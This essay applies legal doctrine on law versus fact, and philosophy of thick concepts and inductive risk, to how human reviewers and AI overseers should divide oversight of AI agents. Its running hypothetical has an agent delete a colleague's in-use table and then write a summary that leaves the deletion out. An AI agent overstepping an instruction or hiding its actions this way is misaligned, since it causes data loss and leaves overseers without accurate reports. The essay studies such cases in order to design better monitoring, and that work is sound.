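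Monaghan's defense of the distinction also gives only limited support to the fact-norm split, because Monaghan holds that even a correct label does not determine who should decide. Judges have always answered some questions of fact themselves, and they leave many decisions about what a norm requires to juries and agencies. Courts create confusion when they choose a decision-maker for sensible practical reasons and then stretch the word "law" or "fact" to fit the choice. Monaghan disagrees with Pardo and Allen about whether the distinction has content of its own, but would still want a reason beyond the label for each allocation.

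*Questions of Fact in the Practice of Law* (2004), a response to Allen and Pardo, tries to draw a usable line between law and fact from what judges do. It accepts their critique as general legal theory but objects that the critique fails to explain how consistently judges use the two terms. It instead defines a question of fact as one that survives the court's initial screening and calls for an inductive inference about the events in dispute, meaning that someone must reason from particular pieces of evidence to a probable conclusion. It treats all other questions as questions of law.

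This test sorts most of the table correctly. Working out what drafters meant also takes inductive reasoning, but that reasoning is about how the statute came into being, so the question counts as law. Negligence is harder to classify because the jury in *Stout* did not need to infer how the boy was hurt. The test fits that case only if a judgment about proper care counts as an inference about the accident. The test would identify work that suits an AI overseer, such as inferring from the timing of log entries which of two agents deleted a database table. It would not show that the overseer does this work well enough for a human to defer to it.

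Sevelin (2019), in *What about the non-legal facts*, objects that Pardo and Allen's practical account adds little to our understanding of the distinction, and proposes dividing "legal" from "non-legal" facts. Those terms suit the descriptive row of the table, where both questions are about what is the case. It is less clear which term would cover a judgment about how careful a railroad should be.

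### Who decides when the rule runs out?

Rules often don't settle the cases people need to decide. Suppose a statute gives a railroad rights over land "adjacent" to its line, and "adjacent" means near or next to. Is a point five miles from a forty-mile railroad adjacent to it? Even after a surveyor confirms the distance and a judge confirms the definition, someone still has to judge whether five miles is near enough. Proctor describes two ways to label that remaining judgment.

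For a formalist, "law" ends where the decision-maker can no longer claim to be describing a rule that an authorized lawmaker made. Everything past that point belongs to the factfinder, including the judgment about whether five miles is near enough. Formalists draw the line there because they think only a lawmaker may make law, and if the judgment used in applying a rule counted as law, everyone who applied a rule would be making law. Proctor calls this "a theory of authority". It does not require law and fact to be different kinds of thing, so a formalist can accept Pardo and Allen's point about ontology and still distinguish the two.

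A functionalist first decides who should answer a question, then labels it law or fact to match. This choice rests on considerations such as who can answer accurately, who is accountable to the public, whether the decision needs to be quick or open to gradual adjustment, and who is more likely to give uniform and predictable answers. In Proctor's history, courts once used these considerations to justify a line they had drawn on other grounds, but during the twentieth century they began using them to decide where to draw it. The most important consideration was whether the answer should apply generally. If one answer about five miles should apply to every railroad, a functionalist will tend to call the question law.

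The sharpest disagreement is over what to call this leftover judgment. Kenneth Culp Davis, an administrative law scholar writing in 1950, regarded it as law, because every application of a legal concept refines what the concept means. He thought courts should say openly that they were leaving some legal questions to agencies for reasons of expertise and efficiency. Another modern approach treats the same judgment as policy, and the formalist treats it as fact. Under all three views, a given case could go to the same agency, but for different reasons.

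Proctor favors the formalist approach, though the 2026 article mostly leaves its defense to other work. The article also identifies a weakness in relying on practical reasons, since they change. Expert agencies gained responsibility in the twentieth century as faith in expertise grew, and juries lost standing as faith in democracy declined. An allocation based on the abilities of AI systems could go out of date much faster, perhaps with the next model. A company that takes the functionalist approach should expect to revisit its choices often.

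### Can the word "factual" justify handing a question to an AI?

If functionalists are right, one natural argument for the fact-norm split is circular. Saying that an AI overseer should decide a question "because it is factual" gives no reason if "factual" only means that the overseer should decide it. The reasons have to come from elsewhere, such as the overseer's measured accuracy on that type of question or the cost of having people do the work. These may be excellent reasons for letting an overseer determine which agent ran a command, whether or not the question is called factual.

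If the formalists are right, classifying a question as factual removes one objection to delegating it to an AI overseer. They count a question as factual when no authorized rule-maker has already settled the answer and the decision-maker is not making a rule for anyone else. An overseer that answers such a question therefore does not take over the humans' power to make rules.

But the formalist line does not determine who the factfinder should be. In American courts, the factfinder may be a jury, a trial judge or an agency, each for different reasons. Founding-era supporters of the jury praised jurors partly because they would apply the law in a way that reflected their community's standards. That reason supports trusting twelve citizens to judge how careful a railroad should be. An AI overseer isn't a member of the community, so it has no comparable claim to make that judgment.

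The formalist argument also works best when each judgment affects only its own case. Monaghan compares the norm that a factfinder improvises while applying a rule to a ticket good for a single trip. A jury's verdict that one railroad was careless does not bind the next jury. But a single AI model may apply the same unstated threshold to thousands of incidents, and the threshold then affects people as a rule would, although nobody with authority has adopted it. The more general its effect, the more a functionalist would want to treat the threshold as a norm and have a human decide it.

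### Was the deletion authorized?

The authorization question in the database example is whether a team member's instruction to "clean up the staging database" covered a table that a colleague was using.

A formalist would start with the rules set by the people in charge. Suppose the team's handbook forbids agents from deleting any table with an active connection. A human establishes what the handbook requires, the overseer finds that the colleague's connection was active, and the conclusion follows without further judgment.

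Now suppose the handbook doesn't cover this, and all anyone can establish about "clean up" is that it means removing clutter. The colleague had opened the table that morning for a throwaway test. The instruction doesn't settle whether the table was clutter, so someone has to judge. A formalist would call that judgment factual and leave it to the AI overseer, and a human would overturn it only if firmly convinced it was wrong. Under this approach, a team that gives vaguer instructions leaves more to the AI's judgment, probably without meaning to.

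A functionalist would compare how well placed the overseer and the team are to decide. The overseer has read the logs and can answer in seconds, but the team knows its own working habits and would bear the consequences of a bad answer. The team will also probably use the phrase "clean up" in many later instructions, so its meaning is worth settling once. These considerations favor a human, at least the first time the problem comes up, so the functionalist would call the question one of norm. If the instruction had been an odd phrase about one temporary file, speed might have mattered more than consistency, and the functionalist could have called much the same question factual.

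The two approaches can thus give the authorization question to different decision-makers on the same evidence. The formalist looks at how far the team's rules extend, and the functionalist at who is better placed to decide, so neither answer depends on whether authorization is "really" a fact.

The instruction also resembles a contract more than a statute, because it concerns a particular job for particular people. Courts disagree about whether the meaning of a contract is a question of law or fact, too. Monaghan discusses a 1984 dispute over marine insurance in which an appeals court called the central question both a mixed question of law and fact and one of "ultimate 'fact'". A concurring judge thought that interpreting a contract raised a question of fact only if the court relied on evidence from outside the document.

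On the concurring judge's view, a human would decide what "clean up" meant if the words were the only evidence. If the overseer then found a chat message in which the team member had described the tables to remove, the question would become factual and the overseer would decide it. The message might well change the right answer, but it is hard to see why it should also change who decides.

A team can avoid much of this difficulty by moving the line between law and fact, as the Supreme Court did with the tomato. It could write a rule that agents may not delete tables in use, and that a table counts as in use if someone has opened it in the past week. A human would then have settled the norm, and the overseer would only have to check the connection log. For cases no rule covers, the team could name who decides and record why. For example, it might let the overseer judge routine deletions because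 the overseer's answers matched the team's in 95 of 100 staged cases, and keep deletions of shared data for a human because other people would bear the loss.

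## Mixed questions: does the conduct meet the standard?

Even with a written rule against deleting tables in use, someone has to decide whether a particular deletion broke it. Monaghan says the words "law" and "fact" cover three separate functions: declaring a general rule, identifying what happened in one case, and deciding whether what happened meets the standard.

A rule as detailed as a ban on deleting tables with active connections can be applied mechanically. Applying a duty to take reasonable care requires much more judgment, and whoever does it often has to fill in part of the rule. Monaghan thinks many courts wrongly assume that every application of law must be either a declaration of law or a finding of fact.

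The fact-norm split makes the same assumption. It has humans declare the norms and the AI overseer identify the facts, but assigns nobody to apply the norms to the facts. Yet a company wants oversight mostly for that step, to learn whether an agent exceeded its authority, tested its code adequately, wrote a misleading summary or caused a loss serious enough to report.

Whether conduct meets a legal standard is called a mixed question of law and fact. In *Not Shaken, Not Stirred* (2026), the federal appeals judge Jon Newman warns that the name is misleading because law and fact stay distinct, unlike the gin and vermouth in a martini. The usual difficulty is how the law applies to the facts. The phrase appears in more than 10,000 court opinions, but federal courts still disagree about what it means and how to review the answers to such questions.

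### Intent as a pure fact

Some questions that look mixed are entirely factual. In *Pullman-Standard v. Swint* (1982), Black employees challenged a manufacturer's seniority system. As the U.S. Supreme Court described it, workers earned seniority within one department and, with few exceptions, lost it if they moved to another. The system was lawful unless it resulted from an intent to discriminate. The trial court upheld it, but the appeals court concluded that the company had intended to discriminate.

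The U.S. Supreme Court held that intent was "a pure question of fact", so the appeals court could reject the trial court's finding only for clear error, even though this one finding could decide the case. The clear-error rule applies equally to "ultimate" facts and the smaller ones that support them.

The ruling depended on the Court's reading of "intent" as the company's actual motive. If the law had instead presumed intent whenever an employer should have foreseen the harm, a judge would have had to decide how much foresight to expect, which is a question about a standard.

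Similarly, suppose a team forbids its agents to conceal a deletion deliberately. Once everyone agrees that an agent left a deletion out of its report, the only open question is whether the agent meant to conceal it. Under *Pullman-Standard*, the overseer would answer that question, and a human would defer to the overseer on whether the agent broke the rule as well as on the evidence.

### The arm's-length sale

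The U.S. Supreme Court developed a general method for mixed questions in *U. S. Bank N. A. v. Village at Lakeridge, LLC* (2018). Lakeridge, a bankrupt company, owed U.S. Bank more than $10 million and its own owner, MBP, another $2.76 million. It proposed a reorganization plan that would reduce both creditors' rights, and U.S. Bank refused. A court could still impose the plan if another affected class of creditors agreed, but the consent of an "insider" did not count, and MBP, as Lakeridge's owner, was plainly an insider.

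Kathleen Bartlett, a member of MBP's board, then offered MBP's $2.76 million claim to Robert Rabkin, a retired surgeon, for $5,000. Rabkin bought it and agreed to the plan. U.S. Bank objected that he was an insider too, because he and Bartlett were in a romantic relationship.

The bankruptcy court found that Rabkin had bought the claim as a speculative investment, and that the couple lived apart and kept separate finances. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, Rabkin was an insider only if his relationship with the company was as close as those listed in the statute and the sale was not at arm's length. The Ninth Circuit reviewed the conclusion that the sale was at arm's length for clear error and let it stand. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the Ninth Circuit should have reviewed that conclusion de novo.

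Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, divided the bankruptcy court's work much as Monaghan would. Choosing the test for an insider was a question of law. Rabkin's motives and the couple's finances were questions of fact. Whether those facts amounted to an arm's-length sale was a mixed question. Appeals courts should review a mixed question de novo if the work of answering it is mostly legal, and for clear error if that work is mostly factual. Legal work means developing principles that will be useful in other cases, while factual work means weighing evidence, judging credibility and handling details too particular to generalize from.

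The Court then narrowed the question in steps. It began with whether Rabkin was an insider. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, that came down to whether the sale was at arm's length, which by the ordinary definition meant whether the parties had acted as if they were strangers. Kagan wrote that this was "about as factual sounding as any mixed question gets". Courts had long used the phrase "arm's length" without elaboration, and another appellate opinion would have done little to guide them. The Court therefore concluded that clear-error review was correct.

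Appeals courts can still decide de novo when a bankruptcy judge misunderstands "arm's length" or invents a new test for it, and they may refine the standard if bankruptcy judges need more guidance to stay consistent. But they may not redo an ordinary decision about whether particular facts amount to an arm's-length sale.

Four justices warned, in a concurring opinion by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, that the standard of review depended on the Ninth Circuit's test, which the Court had accepted without deciding whether it was right. Under a different test, an insider might be anyone whose relationship resembles those in the statute, so a romantic partner who acts like a spouse might qualify even if the sale was fair. Comparing relationships could involve more legal work, and the appeals court might then owe the bankruptcy judge no deference.

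The same thing could happen in AI oversight. An AI overseer that chooses its own definition of "authorized" can make a question about norms look factual, and a human will then defer to its answer. A human therefore needs to approve the definition first.

### Would the answer help decide other cases?

Courts often contradict themselves about mixed questions. *All Mixed Up About Statutes*, by the trial judge Randall Warner (2022), gives an example from Pennsylvania. The state's supreme court said it was well settled that whether something fits a statutory definition is a question of law. A few years earlier, the same court had deferred to a trial court on whether a man met the definition of intellectual disability.

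Warner argues that the court was talking about two activities, clarifying what a statute means and only determining how it applies to one set of events. He distinguishes them by asking whether the decision could refine the statute in a way that applies generally to other cases.

An Ohio court had to decide whether a dog rescue was an "agricultural use" of land. Its answer was an interpretation of the statute, because people would expect the law to treat all dog rescues alike. A California court had to decide whether a victim had suffered "serious bodily injury". Nobody disputed that her eye was swollen, that she could not see out of it for two days or that her vision was blurred for two weeks. But every injury is different, and the appeals court deferred to the trial judge on what it called a close call.

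In other cases, courts have some choice about whether to make a rule. A Colorado court held that the ramp leading to a crosswalk is not part of the crosswalk, which settled the question for every ramp. As Warner points out, the court could have left the question to be decided case by case.

Newman suggests that this choice may explain the pattern better than the amount of legal or factual work does. Courts may want clear rules about when police can search someone, but consider detailed rules for every kind of accident unnecessary or impractical. He also doubts the premise of *Lakeridge*. Applying a broad standard always gives it a more specific meaning, and to him that sounds like legal work no matter how many facts the case involves.

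An older approach that Newman describes would fit the fact-norm split better. In *United States v. McConney* (1984), Judge William Norris of the Ninth Circuit proposed de novo review for mixed questions that require judges to "exercise judgment about the values that animate legal principles". His approach can give a different result from *Lakeridge* in unusual cases. Suppose an agent deletes a colleague's work because that is the only quick way to stop a leak of customers' data. If the circumstances are unlikely to recur, the answer will guide few later decisions, which under *Lakeridge* is a reason to leave the question to the overseer. But answering it requires weighing the colleague's work against the customers' privacy, so under Norris's approach a human would decide.

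Generality is therefore an imperfect guide to whether a question involves norms. The answer to a more general question applies to more cases, but even a question that arises only once may require a choice between values.

### When the doctors disagree

In *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the *Lakeridge* method to military veterans' disability claims. The Department of Veterans Affairs must give a veteran the benefit of the doubt on any issue where the evidence for and against the claim is in "approximate balance".

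Joshua Bufkin served in the Air Force from late 2005 to early 2006. He later claimed benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder, which he linked to his wife's threat to kill herself if he stayed in the service. One doctor diagnosed the disorder without being able to review his military or medical records. Two others concluded he did not meet the criteria. A fourth thought he had the disorder but acknowledged that other doctors might disagree. The department's appeals board found one of the negative reports especially persuasive and decided the evidence was not in balance. A veterans' court upheld that decision under clear-error review.

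The Supreme Court approved the deferential standard by seven votes to two. The department first gives each piece of evidence a weight, which both sides agreed was fact-finding. It then decides whether the evidence as a whole is approximately balanced. This second step involves a legal standard, but the majority thought it was mostly more weighing.

Bufkin compared the decision to one about probable cause, the standard that police must meet for many searches. Appeals courts review probable cause de novo, even though it depends heavily on the facts. The majority saw two differences. Probable cause is a constitutional standard, and courts usually review the application of constitutional standards de novo. It also concerns what a reasonable officer could have believed, and courts refine that standard over time so that police can know in advance what they may do. A ruling on the medical evidence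 about one veteran would offer much less guidance.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought "approximate balance" needed the same kind of development. She expected courts to work out general answers case by case. For example, they could decide whether the evidence is balanced when two doctors support a veteran's claim and two oppose it, and whether it matters that one is the Nobel laureate who discovered the condition and others have just finished medical school. She also argued that the department's appeals board lacked a trial court's usual advantages because it was an appellate body. In her view, Congress had told the veterans' court to review these decisions more closely because the court had been deferring too much.

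The majority has the better argument about Bufkin's four doctors, because another opinion on their reports would give later courts little guidance. Jackson is more persuasive about the general questions. The majority allowed de novo review if the department misunderstands what "approximate balance" means. But if the board habitually counted the doctors on each side and paid little attention to their expertise, a veteran would struggle to prove it from a single decision. An overseer's habits could be just as hard to see in one report.

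### Access to review is separate from deference

Two immigration cases seem to point the other way, because the Supreme Court classed mixed questions as "questions of law". Congress has barred courts from reviewing many immigration decisions but made an exception for questions of law. In *Guerrero-Lasprilla v. Barr* (2020), two deported men asked to reopen their cases long after the deadline. The immigration agency refused because they had not pursued their rights diligently enough. The Court held that applying a legal standard to settled facts counts as a question of law under the exception, so a court could review the refusal.

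In *Wilkinson v. Garland* (2024), a father from Trinidad and Tobago who was facing deportation could apply to stay if his removal would cause his American son "exceptional and extremely unusual" hardship. An immigration judge found that the son's situation did not meet this standard, and an appeals court held that it had no power to review that decision. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the appeals court could review it, because needing to examine the facts closely did not make the question one of fact. The need for close examination did, however, suggest more deferential review. Newman reads parts of this opinion as a departure from *Lakeridge* that *Bufkin* later corrected.

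The conflict looks smaller after *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on March 4, 2026. The Court explained that the earlier immigration cases concerned whether judges could review a decision at all, not how much weight judges should give the agency's answer.

Douglas Urias-Orellana had fled El Salvador with his wife and child. He testified that a hitman had shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the whole family. The family moved several times, but men kept finding and threatening him, and one assaulted him. The immigration judge believed this account but decided that it did not amount to the persecution required for asylum. Under the rule the judge applied, death threats counted as past persecution only if they were menacing enough to cause significant actual suffering or harm.

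The facts were undisputed, and the Supreme Court had to decide who should make the final decision on whether they met the standard. It held unanimously that judges must defer to the agency under substantial-evidence review. It relied on the statute's history. The Court had required deference in a similar case in 1992, and Congress had then written much the same standard into law.

The family had challenged only how the rule about threats was applied, so the Court left the rule itself aside. It noted in its first footnote that the government agreed with the family that courts review the legal standard for persecution de novo. Under that approach, judges would decide how menacing a threat must be in general, while the agency would usually make the final decision on whether the threats against one family were menacing enough.

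This division is hard to maintain. Before the ruling, five appeals courts deferred to the agency on the whole question, and six claimed to defer only on the facts. The Court observed that even those six were "not always careful" to separate the facts from the application of the law, and cited an example from each. A human reviewer with a long queue of escalations is unlikely to do better unless the overseer's report separates the two.

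Valdez (2026), in *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens’ Access*, disputes the Court's reading of its 1992 case, objecting that the case concerned why guerrillas might harm a man, not how severe the harm must be. The objection is serious because a motive is a fact under *Pullman-Standard*, while severity has to be measured against a standard. But Valdez goes too far in describing the new ruling as treating persecution as a strictly factual question. The Court acknowledged that the question was mixed and concluded that Congress wanted deference anyway.

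A company could make the same choice openly. It could state in its policy that reviewers will defer to the overseer on whether a loss was serious, without pretending that seriousness is a fact. It could also let anyone affected ask for a human to review that conclusion, because a right to review does not require the reviewer to decide the question from scratch.

### How the authorization question changes hands

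Applying the *Lakeridge* method to the deleted table means separating the test, the facts and the remaining judgment. Suppose the team has told its agents that "clean up" means removing tables that nobody needs. The overseer finds that a colleague opened the table that morning for a throwaway test and was still connected when the agent deleted it. The remaining judgment is whether this was a table that nobody needed.

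The first time this happens, a human should decide whether an open connection is enough to show that a table is needed, and whether an agent should ask before concluding that it isn't, because the answers will govern later deletions. Suppose the human protects any table opened in the past week, as in the rule suggested earlier, but allows the deletion if whoever opened it agrees. The overseer can then decide most later cases from the log.

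The question returns to a human when a case exposes a gap in the rule:

| Deleted table | What remains to be decided | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The first that a colleague has open | Whether an open table is one that somebody needs | Human, who writes a rule |
| Later ones that people have opened in the past week | Whether the log shows this and the person agreed | AI overseer |
| The first that only a nightly backup program opens | Whether a program counts as "anyone" | Human, who extends the rule |
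| Later ones that only backup programs open | Whether the log shows any other use | AI overseer |
| One whose user replied "should be fine, I think" | Whether this reply, in this conversation, meant yes | AI overseer, subject to clear-error review |

The backup program resembles the Ohio dog rescue, because the team will want to treat all backup programs alike. The hesitant reply is more like the injured eye, because its meaning depends on what the agent and the colleague had been discussing and whether the colleague knew which table the agent meant. Deciding what this reply meant will not settle what the next hesitant reply means.

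Because no losing party can bring an appeal, the overseer has to recognize a new question itself. If it assumes that "anyone" includes backup programs, it will treat the case as routine and never refer it to a human. A safer rule would require the overseer to refer a case whenever it cannot cite a written rule or an earlier human decision that settles the exact question.

In 1949, Lord Denning, an English judge whom Monaghan quotes, offered another way to sort these cases. He treated a conclusion as one of fact if a layperson, properly instructed on the law, could draw it as well as a lawyer. A team could adapt this test by comparing its members' answers with those of a properly instructed overseer.

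### Norms that nobody chose

Routine decisions can also create a norm, because one AI overseer may apply the same unstated standard to every case. Such a norm is hard to notice because, as Monaghan observes, what a decision-maker adds to a rule while applying it is usually invisible. For example, a jury in an accident case may announce only who won, without saying how much care it expected from the driver.

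Suppose a company requires an AI overseer to report "serious" losses to the people affected. The overseer handles 5,000 incidents a year and, without being told to, treats any loss of less than four hours' work as not serious. A human reviewing one of these decisions for clear error would probably uphold it, since losing three hours is arguably not serious. But together the decisions amount to a rule that people are never told about losses of less than four hours. A team that had 40 three-hour losses in a year would lose 120 hours of work without receiving a report.

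Courts have ways to make such rules explicit. Monaghan notes that a series of decisions can lead a court to state one, especially when parties appeal and judges write opinions. *Lakeridge* allows appeals courts to intervene if trial judges need more guidance to stay consistent. Disagreement often prompts correction, as it did in *Urias-Orellana*, where appeals courts were using different standards. But one model applying one threshold may produce no visible disagreement to prompt it.

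The *Lakeridge* test assumes that an ordinary ruling on one sale has little effect on the next. That is a poor assumption in AI oversight when one model decides every case. An update to the model might also change the threshold from four hours to six without anyone deciding that it should.

People create norms this way too. If police rarely stop drivers who are slightly over the speed limit, the effective limit is higher than the one on the sign. Some norms that grow out of practice are sensible, and much of the common law developed through decisions in individual cases. But drivers can learn what the police tolerate and complain about it, whereas employees who never receive a report may not know there is a threshold to challenge.

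An AI's threshold is easier to find than a police force's. The company could write ten versions of one incident, differing only in the number of hours lost, from one to ten, and give each version to the overseer 20 times. Those 200 runs would show roughly where the overseer's answer changes. A human could then decide de novo whether the threshold is in the right place, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

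The experiment would miss a pattern that nobody thought to test for, such as greater leniency when the lost work belongs to a junior employee. Comparing the overseer's past decisions across groups of employees could reveal some of these patterns. The company could then defer to the overseer on individual incidents but give no deference to the threshold implied by those decisions.

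## Findings of fact that contain value judgments

When an AI overseer decides which losses are serious, it is visibly applying a standard, so a company at least knows where to look for the norm. Findings that read like plain reports of fact, such as "the agent sent a deceptive summary" or "no violation found", often depend on value judgments too, although the separability premise requires them to be free of such judgments. The wording may contain an evaluation, the decision to assert something depends on how bad a mistake would be, and somebody has to choose which facts to look for and report.

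### Words that describe and judge at once

Philosophers call words such as "cruel", "selfish" and "tactful" thick, because they both describe and evaluate. Thin words, such as "good", "wrong" and "permissible", evaluate something but describe little about it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains, calling an act selfish normally criticizes it, but a bad act is selfish only if the person put their own interests ahead of someone else's.

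The term "thick concept" comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who describes the use of such concepts in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) as both "world-guided" and "action-guiding". People can apply "coward" or "lie" rightly or wrongly, and they usually agree about new cases. When one of these words applies, someone often has a reason to act, though other reasons may outweigh it.

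A finding such as "the agent lied" both describes and criticizes the agent's conduct, so it is hard to place in a scheme that gives facts to AI and norms to humans. If it counts as a finding of fact, the AI overseer has already criticized the agent by making it. If it counts as a judgment about norms, humans have to decide a question that depends heavily on the evidence.

One solution is for the AI overseer to replace each thick word with a neutral description and for a human to add the criticism or withhold it. This relies on a view that Williams discusses, in which a thick word is a description with a recommendation attached, so a neutral word could pick out exactly the same things. Williams doubts that a neutral equivalent always exists, because people need to understand why anyone cares about the distinction a word draws before they can extend it to new cases. An outsider can learn to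 extend the word without sharing the community's values, but has to grasp their point in imagination. An AI overseer might therefore use a team's thick words correctly without having the team's values, but it would still be applying those values.

Hilary Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy*, shows how hard it is to find a neutral equivalent for "cruel". The obvious candidate, "causing deep suffering", does not have the same meaning. Before anesthesia, surgeons caused their patients great pain but were not normally being cruel. Someone who corrupts a young person to stop them from fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels any obvious pain.

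The best reply is in Elstein and Hurka's *From Thick to Thin* (2009), which accepts that nobody can work out which acts a thick word covers without making evaluations, but denies that this makes the word impossible to analyze. The word's descriptive part may only limit which acts it could cover, and the evaluation then determines which ones it does. For example, they suggest that "distributively just" means roughly "good because of some feature of how the benefits are shared out", without naming the feature. People who disagree about whether that feature is equality or reward for merit are still using the same concept.

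Elstein and Hurka also allow that the description itself can contain a value judgment. In their analysis, a courageous person accepts harm, or the risk of it, for goods greater than that harm. "Reckless" seems to work similarly, since a reckless agent takes a risk that is too great for what it stands to gain. An overseer can estimate the risk and the gain, but deciding how much risk is too much requires a norm.

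Elstein and Hurka may well be right that thick words such as "reckless" have separate descriptive and evaluative parts, but this does not support the fact-norm split, because the evaluation helps determine which acts count as reckless. An AI overseer therefore cannot establish that an agent was reckless and leave all the evaluating to a human.

The objection to the split is also narrower than Putnam's attack on the fact-value distinction. Millgram, in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, rejects that distinction too, but doubts that thick concepts are enough to refute it. Even if they aren't, a thick word in a report can settle a question about norms without the reader noticing.

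### Splitting "deceptive"

Suppose the agent that deleted the colleague's table writes a two-sentence summary of its work: it has cleaned up the staging database, and all tests pass. The agent does not mention the table. The overseer reports that the summary was deceptive.

A neutral substitute such as "caused a reader to believe something false" covers too much, because a hurried reader can misunderstand an accurate summary. Adding that the agent intended the false belief helps, but the definition would still cover an agent that runs a decoy server to mislead intruders, which the company may have asked it to do. The new definition may also cover too little, because some people would still call a summary deceptive if the agent left out the deletion because it had learned to write short, cheerful summaries.

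Omissions are the hardest cases. A two-sentence summary of a 400-step session leaves out nearly everything the agent did. Leaving out the files it opened seems harmless, but leaving out the deletion does not, because the team was entitled to know about it. On Elstein and Hurka's pattern, "deceptive" might mean something like "wrong because it left people with a false belief about something they were entitled to know", and what people are entitled to know is a question of norm.

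The analysis is still useful because it shows what the overseer should report instead. The overseer could state that the summary did not mention the deletion, that the agent had listed the colleague's connection four minutes before deleting the table, and that someone who read only the summary would probably think nobody had lost any data. A human could then decide whether the team was entitled to more information. The overseer would also report whether the agent meant to mislead, since American courts treat intent as a fact.

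For routine cases, the company could write a rule, as with tables in use, that defines a deceptive summary as one that omits the deletion of another person's data. But a manager who reads that agents sent 12 deceptive summaries last month will probably still conclude that they lied 12 times, so "omitted a deletion" would be a safer label. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether the criticism is part of a thick word's meaning or only something people convey by using it. That hardly matters here, because the manager would take the word as criticism either way.

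### How sure is sure enough?

Even an overseer that uses only neutral words has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to assert something. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this decision involves values. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must judge how much is enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

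Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. An overseer faces it in two forms, which *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) calls false alarm risk and missed detection risk. The paper's monitors score a model's output as the model produces it and raise an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer missed detections but more false alarms.

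The best threshold depends on the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that an agent committed a violation, c_f the cost of a false alarm and c_m the cost of a miss. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the overseer reports a violation, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_f, because the report is a mistake only if there was no violation. If it doesn't report one, the expected cost is p × c_m. Reporting is better when

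p × c_m > (1 − p) × c_f

which rearranges to

p > c_f / (c_f + c_m)

If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If it costs nine times as much, the threshold is 10%. Now suppose three overseers examine the same incident and all conclude that there is a 5% chance of a violation:

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Report if p is above | What the overseer writes when p is 5% |
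|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | No violation found |
| 9 times as much | 10% | No violation found |
| 99 times as much | 1% | Possible violation |

The overseers agree about the evidence and the probability, but their reports differ because they weigh false alarms and misses differently. A human who reads "no violation found" cannot tell whether the chance of a violation was 0.1% or 40%, or whose losses the overseer counted. A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, while a miss may hurt a colleague who had no say in the threshold for reporting a violation.

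A company may also decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm without realizing it. Suppose its reviewers have time only for incidents with a probability above 30%, so the company sets the threshold there. It is then acting as if a miss were only about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, because 0.7/0.3 is about 2.3. Its managers may have approved the staffing budget without realizing that it implied this ratio, which they might reject if asked.

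Inductive risk affects the initial decision to trust an overseer. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Rudner's argument to conclusions that researchers draw from machine-learning test scores. Its example is a challenge in which models predicted people's life outcomes poorly. If researchers wrongly concluded that such outcomes are hard to predict, social policy could become less effective. If they wrongly concluded the opposite, governments could misdirect public money and harm the people they meant to help. Similarly, a test score alone cannot establish that an overseer is accurate enough to deserve deference, because someone has to decide which errors the company can accept.

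### Would reporting probabilities solve the problem?

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Richard Jeffrey (1956) argued that scientists should give probabilities and leave it to others to accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus, and a doctor wants to give it to children while a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis will serve one of them badly. Always using the strictest standard would be too strict for the vet. If the scientist instead tells both how probable the hypothesis is, each can weigh the consequences of a mistake for themselves.

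An AI overseer could do the same, for example by reporting a 5% chance that the agent hid the deletion deliberately. A security team could investigate, while a manager deciding whether to reword the agent's instructions could reasonably ignore so small a chance. This is a large improvement on "no violation found" because the people who will bear the consequences can choose the threshold for acting.

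Rudner had anticipated this proposal and objected that a scientist who states a probability is accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is, which raises the same problem. Jeffrey replied that accepting hypotheses about probabilities isn't a scientist's job either, though he considered this objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. The difficulty seems manageable for an overseer, because a company can test the overseer's probabilities on staged incidents. About one in 20 of the incidents that the overseer gives a 5% chance of being violations should turn out to be violations. People at the company would still have to decide how large a discrepancy to tolerate, but they could do so openly.

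The format of a report can reintroduce value judgments. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion partly by considering how science advisers have to communicate their results. If an incident form offers only "low", "medium" and "high", the overseer must decide whether 5% is low, which is much like deciding whether to report it.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas (2000) gives the strongest reply to Jeffrey, arguing that scientists take inductive risks long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose methods, classify evidence and interpret results. Someone who receives only the final probability cannot weigh those risks.

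Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, which regulators used in setting limits on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. The researchers gave rats different doses for two years and then examined their livers for tumors. Pathologists later classified the same slides twice more, once for the US Environmental Protection Agency and once for the paper industry, and got different counts each time. In the last review, seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they decided by majority vote.

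A pathologist who treats every borderline slide as harmless will make dioxin look safer, which may lead to weak regulation and more illness. Treating them all as cancer will make dioxin look more dangerous, which may impose needless costs on industry. Maine relaxed its rules after the last review, so how the pathologists handled borderline slides had consequences that a probability calculated from their counts would not reflect.

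An overseer also has to classify evidence. Suppose the agent asked for a list of active connections, but its transcript preserves only the top half of the reply, and the colleague's name was in the bottom half. The overseer puts the chance of deliberate concealment at 12% if it assumes the agent saw the whole list, and at 3% if it assumes the agent saw only the top half. A security team with a 10% threshold would investigate at 12% and drop the matter at 3%, without knowing that the overseer's estimate depended on its assumption about what the agent saw.

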